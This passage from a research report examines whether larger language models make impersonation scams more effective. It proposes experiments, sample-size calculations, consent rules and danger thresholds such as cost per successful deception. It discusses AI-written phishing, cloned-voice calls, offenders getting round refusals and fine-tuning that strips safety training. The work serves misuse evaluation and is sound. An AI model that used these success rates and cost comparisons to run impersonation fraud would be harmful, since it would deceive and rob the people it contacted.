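| Hackenburg and colleagues, single messages | Nobody | One written message | Opinion | 25,982 participants | Yes | Yes, parameters |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Nobody | Typed chat | Opinion | 76,977 participants | No | Yes, compute |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Nobody | Typed chat | Opinion, small commitments | 10,101 participants | No, information cards | No |

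Only the two trials by Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of model size, and the models in those trials did not pose as anyone. In the studies where an AI posed as someone, the researchers used either a single model or several that differed in much more than size.

The compliance rates in these experiments have such different denominators that ranking the experiments by them would be meaningless. Gressel and colleagues report compliance of 46% for the AI and 18% for the humans among the 22 people who finished the week. If the ten who withdrew count as not complying, the rates fall to 31% and 12.5% of the 32 who enrolled.

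### Evidence for each step of a scam

There is no evidence on whether model size affects the first step, getting people to answer. It probably doesn't for phone calls, since the model plays no part until someone picks up. It could for text messages, since the opening message affects whether anyone replies.

The evidence on how model size affects the second step, accepting a false identity, comes from automated tests. In these tests, larger speech models score as closer to the original speaker, but large and small language models differ little at imitating a person's writing. No study has cleanly compared model sizes using human judges.

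The evidence is best for the third step, following the request, but that evidence is about opinions. The petition and donation experiments measured actions but did not isolate the effect of model size.

### A study that would fill the gap

The cleanest design would use one family of models with downloadable weights and give every size the same post-training. In the *Science* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained each open model on the same 100,000 general conversations. Their smaller Qwen1.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a 180-fold difference in compute. That family is old, but a newer one with a similar range would work.

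The study would need more than two model sizes. In the single-message trial, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that individual models departed from the size trend with a standard deviation of 0.98 points. That variation alone gives the gap between any two models a typical error of 0.98 × √2 ≈ 1.4 points, when the expected gain from a tenfold increase in size was only 2.9. Testing four or five sizes reduces this error, which recruiting more people cannot do, and adding a second model family would help further.

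Models of every size would use the same false identities. To impersonate an institution, they could pose as a payments office invented for the study, which would have a plausible reason to contact participants, like the payroll office in the Arizona State calls. They would also pose as a fellow participant, to test whether they pass as human. To test impersonation of specific people, the researchers could recruit pairs of friends, as in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, with one friend in each pair agreeing beforehand to be imitated.

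The impostor has to ask for something real but harmless. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), researchers warned participants about a suspicious login to an account that existed only for the study and had no personal value. An impersonation study could similarly have the impostor ask for the access code to a study account holding a few dollars of the participant's earnings. The researchers would pay those earnings in full whether or not the participant shared the code.

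Researchers also need to define compliance in advance. In Figueiredo and colleagues' calls, 48 of the 116 people who withheld the information put the caller off and started a callback procedure. Calling back on an official number is about the best thing a target can do, so it should have its own category. Three participants deliberately gave false information, which a careless researcher would count as success for the impostor.

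The researchers would ask each person who they thought had contacted them before the debriefing, because hindsight would bias the answer afterwards, as it probably did in Gressel and colleagues' trial. This would let them measure belief in the false identity separately from compliance with the request. Another group would get the same request from the same models, but with the sender truthfully identified as an AI working for the researchers. If model size increased compliance just as much in this group, the gain would come from persuasion and not from impersonation.

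### The human baseline

The human callers should be skilled and paid by results, since callers with six hours of training are a weak baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people cause harm, recommends testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combined condition measures uplift and is closest to current practice in scam compounds.

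It also means checking that nobody in the human-only group is using a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of contamination as a threat to such trials, along with developers updating a model halfway through. It offers 33 guidelines, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, has only preliminary advice on uplift studies.

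Uplift experiments are further along for weapons than for impersonation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. The study invited over 7,000 non-experts and ended up with 527 usable teams. An impersonation study would need fewer specialists, because most participants would be ordinary people answering their phones.

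### The statistical model

The analysis would relate compliance to compute as follows:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·x + c·T + d·(x × T) + v·V + s

Here p is the probability that a person complies, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Modeling the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted probability between 0% and 100%, which fitting a straight line to the percentages would not do.

- *a* is the starting level, for the smallest model with standard post-training, in text, in an average scenario.
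- *x* is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute relative to the smallest model's, so *b* is the gain in log-odds from each tenfold increase. This is the number the study exists to find.
- *T* is 1 for models with a second kind of post-training and 0 for the standard kind. *c* is the effect of that post-training on the smallest model, and *d* is how much it changes the slope.
- *V* is 1 for a phone call and 0 for text, and *v* is the difference between them.
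- *s* raises or lowers compliance for each scenario, since some stories work better than others whichever model tells them.

The *d* term matters because the effect of scale can depend on post-training. In the *Science* trials, the slope was 1.39 points lower for models with their developers' own post-training than for models that all received the same post-training (95% interval 0.11 to 2.72). Those trials also used the logarithm of compute, and a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line. Compliance might behave differently, so the analysis here should also compare a flexible curve with a straight line.

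Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises compliance from 16% to 20%. The odds go from 0.190 to 0.25, a ratio of about 1.31, so *b* is ln 1.31 ≈ 0.27. The next tenfold increase would raise compliance to about 25%, and the one after that to 30%. For a scam that fools 1% of people, a tenfold increase with the same *b* would raise the rate to 1.3%.

The analysis should also let the slope differ between scenarios. In the single-message trial, the slope averaged 1.26 per unit of the natural logarithm of model size, with a standard deviation of 0.87 across political issues. If the slope varies as much across scam stories, relative to its average, a study with three stories would have a typical error of (0.87 / 1.26) / √3 ≈ 40% of the average slope, even with unlimited participants. With ten stories, the error would fall to about 22%.

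The workplace email results show why studies should test more than one story. For the emails that *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* calls "timely" phishing, 10.3% of recipients clicked on the AI-written ones and 6.7% on the human-written ones. For "common" phishing, the figures were 4.8% and 4.5%. The AI's advantage may not really differ between the two kinds (p ≈ 0.07), but researchers who tested only one kind could have concluded either that AI-written emails work better or that they work about as well as human-written ones.

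### How many people it would take

For a simple comparison of two sizes, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Sixteen percent is about the share of Yu and colleagues' 644 people who went along with the caller. Detecting a rise from there to 20% takes

n = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.16) / 0.04² ≈ 1,440 people per group.

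*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required sample size to about 2,450.

Testing a wide range of model sizes reduces the number of people needed. If *b* is 0.27, compliance would rise from 16% to 26% over a 180-fold range in compute, and comparing the two ends of that range would need only about 260 people per group. Detecting the slope with four evenly spaced sizes would need roughly 235 people per size. These figures are minimums because they don't include variation between models and scenarios.

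Experiments that use phone calls can also need fewer people. If the software picks the model at random only when someone answers, the researchers can leave out everyone who never answers without biasing the comparison. At the 31.5% response rate in Yu and colleagues' experiment, they would then need to call about 745 people per group instead of 1,440.

The human baseline is harder to enlarge because some operators will be better than others. If differences between operators account for 2% of the variation in compliance (an invented figure), 20 operators can give no more statistical precision than 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 independent participants, however many people each one contacts. The study would need several dozen operators.

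*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes a different view of sample size, arguing that uplift studies can't rely on traditional statistical significance and should combine numbers with close observation of what participants do. That makes sense for laboratory work and probably for week-long friendships, but it is less convincing for phone calls. At ViKing's cost of about 39 cents each, 1,440 calls would cost about $560, far less than paying the participants.

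### What could distort the slope

Identity tests can't show improvement with model size when even the smallest model fools nearly everyone, and listening tests with cloned voices have nearly reached that point. Very low success rates are just as much of a problem. If only 1% of people comply with the smallest model, detecting the same *b* between two models that differ tenfold in size would take about 19,000 people per group. Pilot tests can find scenarios between these extremes. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly chose issues for their single-message trial on which earlier research had shown that people could be persuaded in either direction.

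A test that counts refusals as failures, as Dementaviciute and colleagues' test did, can make refusal look like inability. Researchers should record refusals separately and publish the success rate both with and without them. The rate without refusals isn't perfect, because a model may refuse the scenarios in which it would have done best.

Weak instructions can hide a model's ability too, as they did in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. Identical instructions may suit one model size better than another. A reasonable compromise is to test each size with both a common set of instructions and its own best set, chosen after the same number of pilot conversations for every size.

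A subtler problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model then performs better than its own compute would suggest. If distillation makes the smallest model behave as if it had three times its actual compute, the measured slope over a hundredfold range falls by about a quarter (log₁₀ 3 / 2 ≈ 0.24). The flatter line would still describe what a fraudster could do with the small model, but it would poorly predict the effect of further scaling. The family should therefore consist of models trained separately.

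People may also leave early because a weak model is dull or incoherent. In the single-message trial, 2.17% of those assigned to the smallest model dropped out, compared with 0.52% overall. The difference was harmless there, but it could be large over a week of chatting, and analyzing only those who finished would then overstate how often people comply with the small models. Counting everyone who leaves after their first contact as not complying avoids this bias.

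Finally, the public changes over time. In June 2026, 58% of American adults said they received suspected scam attempts every day, according to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026). If suspicion is rising, a model tested next year will look weaker than an equally good one tested now. Researchers should therefore test all the model sizes in the same weeks. In later rounds, they should retest one old model with fixed weights, so they can compare each new model with it under the same conditions.

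### Consent and debriefing

Telling people that a contact is staged changes how they respond, as the warnings before ViKing's calls did. Researchers who want natural behaviour therefore usually withhold some information from participants.

The studies differ in how much information researchers withheld from participants. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent its staff simulated phishing emails with no consent or debriefing specific to the study, although staff knew in general that such exercises took place. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), also in a workplace, the researchers obtained a waiver of consent, explained everything by email afterwards and gave people 60 days to opt out. Participants in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* consented to a wider project on how well they "understand themselves and others", but were not told they would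 receive phishing emails. The login study recruited only people who had already agreed to research that might involve deception.

The login study's approach seems the best fit. People would agree, some weeks ahead, that a few of the contacts they receive over the next two months may be staged, without learning which. They would be warier than the general public, so the measured compliance rates would probably be too low. The slope of compliance against model size may be more reliable, since every model would face the same wary people. But wary people may be especially likely to notice the slips that small models make, which would exaggerate the benefit of size.

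This kind of consent also puts participants at risk, because many will get real scam calls during those two months and some may play along, thinking the calls are part of the study. The consent form would have to tell them to treat every suspicious contact as a real scam.

Researchers may usually deceive participants only if they debrief them promptly. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, which used actors to study how bystanders behave, adds that participants must be free to withdraw after learning the truth. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written text and a compulsory quiz to make sure that people had understood. Yu and colleagues planned a discussion and a talk about fraud instead of seeking extra consent, but the pandemic disrupted this, and the debriefing was still unfinished when they published in 2023, nearly two years after the calls. Given the participants' ages, some probably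 died without learning that the agency was fake.

Ethics boards also limit what researchers can stage. Gressel and colleagues' board allowed deception because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and no honest alternative was feasible. The researchers screened people for distress, and staff reviewed the chats twice a day. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that deception is never justified if it significantly harms bystanders. As its title suggests, anti-fraud laws can also hinder research.

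These limits rule out a fake kidnapping or a request for someone's savings, and probably a fake romance lasting months. They would also exclude many people with dementia, a group that made up 82 of Yu and colleagues' 644 participants. Posing as a real bank is also questionable, because its staff would have to deal with worried customers. Researchers can avoid deception, as in *Engineered Persuasion*, but then they learn only what people say they would do.

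A harmless request is therefore only a proxy for a harmful one, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends checking that such proxies predict the real outcome. That will be difficult for fraud. In Yu and colleagues' data, 6.7% of the people who went along with the fake agency reported having been fraud victims, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics. The difference could be due to chance, or past victims may have learned to be careful. People who are easily deceived may also often not realise it, in which case asking about past fraud can't validate the test.

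## What a danger threshold for impersonation should measure

A developer who knows how often people comply with an AI impostor still needs a threshold for adding safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes four kinds. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Risk thresholds set an unacceptable likelihood and severity of harm, which are hard to estimate. Capability thresholds are a compromise based on what the model can do. Outcome thresholds are based on how much the model would help someone carry out a particular harmful plan.

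In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) come close to setting a threshold for impersonation. They would call a risk intolerable if AI-assisted attacks "outpace status quo techniques" at extracting sensitive information or cloning identities for fraud. But they don't say whether outpacing means fooling a larger share of people, fooling them more cheaply, or letting more criminals try.

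### One example and five thresholds

Suppose a human caller succeeds in 2% of calls, at a cost of $10 each. An AI succeeds in only 1%, but its calls cost $0.20 each. The cost per success is the cost of a call divided by the success rate:

human: $10 / 0.02 = $500

AI: $0.20 / 0.01 = $20

In an invented example, a fraudster with $10,000 could pay for 1,000 human calls and deceive 20 people, or 50,000 AI calls and deceive 500. Each AI call is half as likely to succeed, but the fraudster's cost per victim falls from $500 to $20. The table applies five possible thresholds to these numbers.

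| Threshold | Premise | Trigger | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance rate | A given rate means the same danger for any model in any year | The AI succeeds in, say, 1.5% of calls | Not triggered |
| Parity with skilled human impostors | Fraud is limited mainly by how convincing the best impostors are | The AI succeeds at least as often as a skilled caller | Not triggered |
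| Uplift to unskilled offenders | Skill is scarce, and a model can supply it | Novices do significantly better with the model than without it | Unknown without a test on novices |
| Cost per successful deception | Fraudsters make as many attempts as they can afford | The AI's cost per success falls below, say, a tenth of a human's | Triggered |
| Observed harm | Records can show which losses AI caused | Losses from AI impersonation pass a set amount | Not triggered until victims report losses |

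### Fixed rates and human parity

In a July 2025 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu and colleagues set a fixed early-warning line at 60% successful persuasion. They had 8,913 people discuss topics such as nuclear energy with language models, and counted a conversation as a success if the person's rating moved in the intended direction, even by one point out of ten. Only one of nine models passed 60% with people, but eight of ten did when the target was another language model. In their 2026 update, newer models persuaded AI targets 82% to 99% of the time, so the line no longer separates one model from another.

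Dementaviciute and colleagues argue that a persuasion score is informative about the setting where it was measured but much less so about other tasks. For example, in Tu and colleagues' phone scam experiment, one recorded payroll message possibly tricked 10.33% of people, while the standard tax message possibly tricked 0.67%. A 5% threshold would have flagged the payroll message but not the tax message, though neither involved a language model.

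A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the scenario, targets and denominator fixed, and using the rate only to compare models on that one test. For misuse, the threshold should use the success rate without refusals, because offenders will try to bypass them.

Setting the threshold at parity with human callers avoids an arbitrary percentage, because an easy scenario is easy for the humans too. But a model can make fraud much cheaper long before it reaches parity. The AI in the example would cost less per victim than the human as long as its success rate stayed above 0.04% ($0.20 / $500).

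Parity is still the better measure for frauds with few possible targets, where the price of a call hardly matters and a failed attempt puts people on guard.

### Uplift to unskilled offenders

For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum reports a consensus around "non-expert uplift". A model crosses the threshold if it helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources do. An equivalent test for impersonation would be a trial in which novices make scam calls to consenting participants, some with the model's help and some without.

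The result depends on what the novices without the model are allowed to use. If they can use last year's models, the baseline rises every year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a warning by Alaga and Chen that this could produce a "boiling frog" effect, with total risk rising unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raised novices' success rate by 10% relative to the previous model, no single step would look significant, but the final rate would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). A baseline fixed at, for example, the tools of 2023 would reveal the increase, although the Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run.

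There is also reason to doubt that the idea transfers to fraud. A novice with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, but a novice who learns to impersonate a bank clerk only adds one con artist to the many who already exist. The best reply is that a model could help many novices at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists as an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across a population of novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that lets one attacker do enormous damage.

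*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a method for estimating how much risk AI adds. Its scenarios include phishing by the least capable class of attacker. For each scenario, the method subtracts the estimated risk without AI from the estimated risk if all the attackers use AI fully. A similar model for impersonation would need the compliance rates that nobody has yet measured.

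### Cost per successful deception

The cost of the model hardly matters now for written scams. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports that generating a personalised email costs $0.002 to $0.004. Even if only one email in 10,000 worked, generating the emails would cost at most $40 per victim.

A cost threshold can mislead because much of the cost may have nothing to do with the model. A fraudster also needs telephone numbers and bank accounts that can receive stolen money. If these add $300 per victim for both human and AI callers, the example's totals become $800 for the human and $320 for the AI, and the AI's cost advantage falls from 25-fold to 2.5-fold. The comparison also depends on the human caller's wage, which determined whether the AI calls were worth making in Heiding and colleagues' estimates.

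A developer can answer this by counting the other costs and publishing the wage it assumed. It would also have to repeat the calculation when prices fall, even if the model stays the same. Because a small model is cheaper to run, it might cross a cost threshold that a larger, more convincing model does not.

Cost per success seems the best single measure for mass fraud, and parity seems the best for fraud with few targets. A developer could set a threshold for each and act when a model crosses either one.

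### Observed harm

A threshold based on real losses avoids the artificiality of experiments, but it triggers safeguards only after the losses have occurred. Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds for severe risks should prevent harm instead of responding to it.

Records of losses can also lag behind the scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, covers "authorised push payment" scams, in which the victim makes the transfer. It notes that investment scam claims reported in 2025 probably include many scams from before October 2024, because victims can take a long time to realise what has happened.

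Criminals can also move from one category of fraud to another, which may partly explain how British losses changed in 2025. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that losses to impersonation fell by 12% that year, while losses to investment fraud rose by 40% and losses to romance fraud, which also involves a false identity, rose by 23%.

Observed harm is more useful as a check on the other thresholds. If investigators keep finding that fraudsters used a model that had passed its tests, the developer should change the tests.

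### Acting on uncertain results

Suppose the AI's 1% success rate comes from 10 successes in 1,000 test calls. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Raman and colleagues describe two possible rules, one that compares the threshold with the average estimate and one that compares it with the upper end of the interval. If the interval includes the threshold, they recommend testing a larger sample.

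Using the upper end of the interval is more cautious and also rewards careful testing, because a company that tests only a few people gets a wide interval and has to treat its model as more dangerous.

An alert threshold allows for improvement between tests. If the capability threshold is parity with the human caller's 2%, and success rates have risen by up to a third between tests, the alert threshold should be 1.5%, because 1.5% × 4/3 = 2%. The upper end of 1.8% is above the alert threshold, so the developer would run a bigger test. If 100 of 10,000 calls in that test succeeded, the upper end would fall to 1.2%, and the developer could continue without extra safeguards for now. Companies leave different amounts of room between their tests and their thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

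The cautious figure for a cost threshold is the lower end of the cost range. If the AI's true success rate were 1.8%, each success would cost about $11 instead of $20.

Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold shouldn't treat every detectable increase as intolerable, because that would discourage developers from building sensitive tests. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm is acceptable, which companies seldom specify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 16% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI hadn't explicitly linked its definition of severe harm to its capability thresholds.

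### Why size can't decide which models to test

Testing only the largest models would save money but could miss dangerous ones. In the 2025 experiment with human participants, Liu and colleagues found the same success rate, 47.2%, for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. A Qwen model with 72 billion did worst, at 41.1%. These models also differ in training, so size may still have an effect, but someone who chose which models to test by parameter count could easily choose the wrong ones.

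The Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute as a first filter and then comparing the remaining models with a reference model. For impersonation, that filter could miss a small model trained on one person's messages, which is how Shi and colleagues got their most convincing imitations.

A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. GPT-4o became more persuasive through post-training alone. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. Retesting after post-training seems especially important for impersonation, because developers often use post-training to make a model more polite and natural in tone, which would also help an impostor.

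### The model or the whole system?

A scam call depends on the voice and the telephone line as well as the language model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models. Raman and colleagues focus on models because a single large model is usually central to the products built on it.

Testing the model alone would miss too much of what makes an impersonation succeed or fail. A familiar voice calling from a trusted number might make a mediocre model convincing, and a slow connection might give a good one away. But if the threshold applied only to finished systems, the system a criminal uses might never be tested, because the criminal may assemble it after the developer has released the model.

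A sensible compromise would be to test each model in a reference system built from the best voice and telephone software that an offender could easily get. Running an old and a new model in the same system would show how much the new model adds. Changing the voice while keeping the model would show how much the voice adds. Companies that sell voice cloning could have their own threshold. A developer that later lets its model place phone calls should test again, even if the model hasn't changed.

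Developers would need to use the same reference system. The Frontier Model Forum points out that in tests of hacking, companies give their models different tools and instructions, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Open-weight models

Because developers can't control open-weight models after release, Tse and colleagues argue that these models should have lower capability thresholds than models that stay on a company's servers. They also want developers to measure how capable a well-resourced offender could make the model with further training. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and one skilled group can then publish the altered version for everyone else.

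Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold for open-weight models that is well below the level of human experts, perhaps halfway. They have biological and similar weapons in mind, but in the phone example halfway would be 1%, the AI's success rate. The AI would therefore reach the threshold if its developer planned to release the weights, but not if the developer kept them private.

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is unlikely to prevent impersonation, though Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models. Their view makes sense for instructions on growing a virus, but a model can learn to sound like a bank clerk or somebody's daughter from ordinary conversation, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model.

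Tse and colleagues accept that releasing a model adds minimal risk if equally good ones are already available to download. But Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release against earlier ones, since developers can't take those back and the total risk keeps growing. Releasing a model in stages partly addresses this problem. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners examined before its developer published the weights.

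Tse and colleagues would also let the threshold depend on how much harm a society can absorb. This is awkward for a model that people can download anywhere, because its release might be tolerable in a country where banks check unusual payments but not in one where they don't.

### The case for relying on other defences

Raman and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should cover smaller harms that compound. One argument for leaving fraud out is that it causes many moderate losses instead of a single catastrophe. But if the AI in the example made a million calls a day and each victim lost $500, it would deceive 10,000 people a day and take about $1.8 billion a year.

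A harder objection is that impersonation relies on ordinary communication skill. A model that can reassure a worried bank customer can also pose as the bank, so removing one ability would damage the other. But a developer could respond to a crossed threshold by restricting use instead, such as by checking who is running thousands of similar calls or requiring proof of consent before cloning a voice. These safeguards depend on the developer controlling access, so the objection remains strong for open-weight models.

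The third argument is that defences outside the model would do more good. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that people can no longer detect fakes reliably, and that defence should focus on the victim's decision instead. Ashraf's method, to pause, check and confirm before complying, sounds sensible but is still a set of hypotheses to test. Ashraf also predicts that fraudsters will adapt by answering the victim's confirmation call in a cloned voice.

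The evidence about banks is better. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised payment scams up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop the payment. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. The fall was worth £73 million a year, compared with £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for the banks. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

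The rule probably caused some of the fall, but it is hard to tell how much. It applied to all the banks at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics notes that losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates, where the incentive to improve was strongest, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. The 21% covers every kind of authorised scam and reflects all the banks' controls together, so it doesn't show how well payment delays work against impostors.

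Reimbursement protects victims, but it doesn't stop the crime or take the money back from the criminals. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost, or £316 million over 18 months.

Checks by bank staff can stop a payment. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police if a customer seems to be the victim of a scam. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. This is the industry's own estimate, and the scheme can't help someone who sends the money from home.

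The case for caller authentication, which verifies where a call comes from, rests more on reasoning than on results. UK Finance says that 17% of authorised payment fraud starts through telecoms and 66% online, so even perfect authentication couldn't stop most of it. It would presumably help more against criminals posing as bank staff or police, who often phone their victims, but these figures don't measure its effect.

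Developers should account for defences such as bank warnings when they set thresholds. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects thresholds to change as the infrastructure around AI adapts. A realistic test could require the AI impostor to win a participant's trust and persuade them to proceed despite a bank's warning.

Even good defences might not offset a large fall in costs. Defences that cut the AI's success rate in the example by 21% would raise its cost per victim only from $20 to about $25. Raising it to the human caller's $500 would take a 96% cut. But a bank can stop a suspicious payment without knowing whether a human or an AI made the call, so its checks also work against models criminals have already downloaded.
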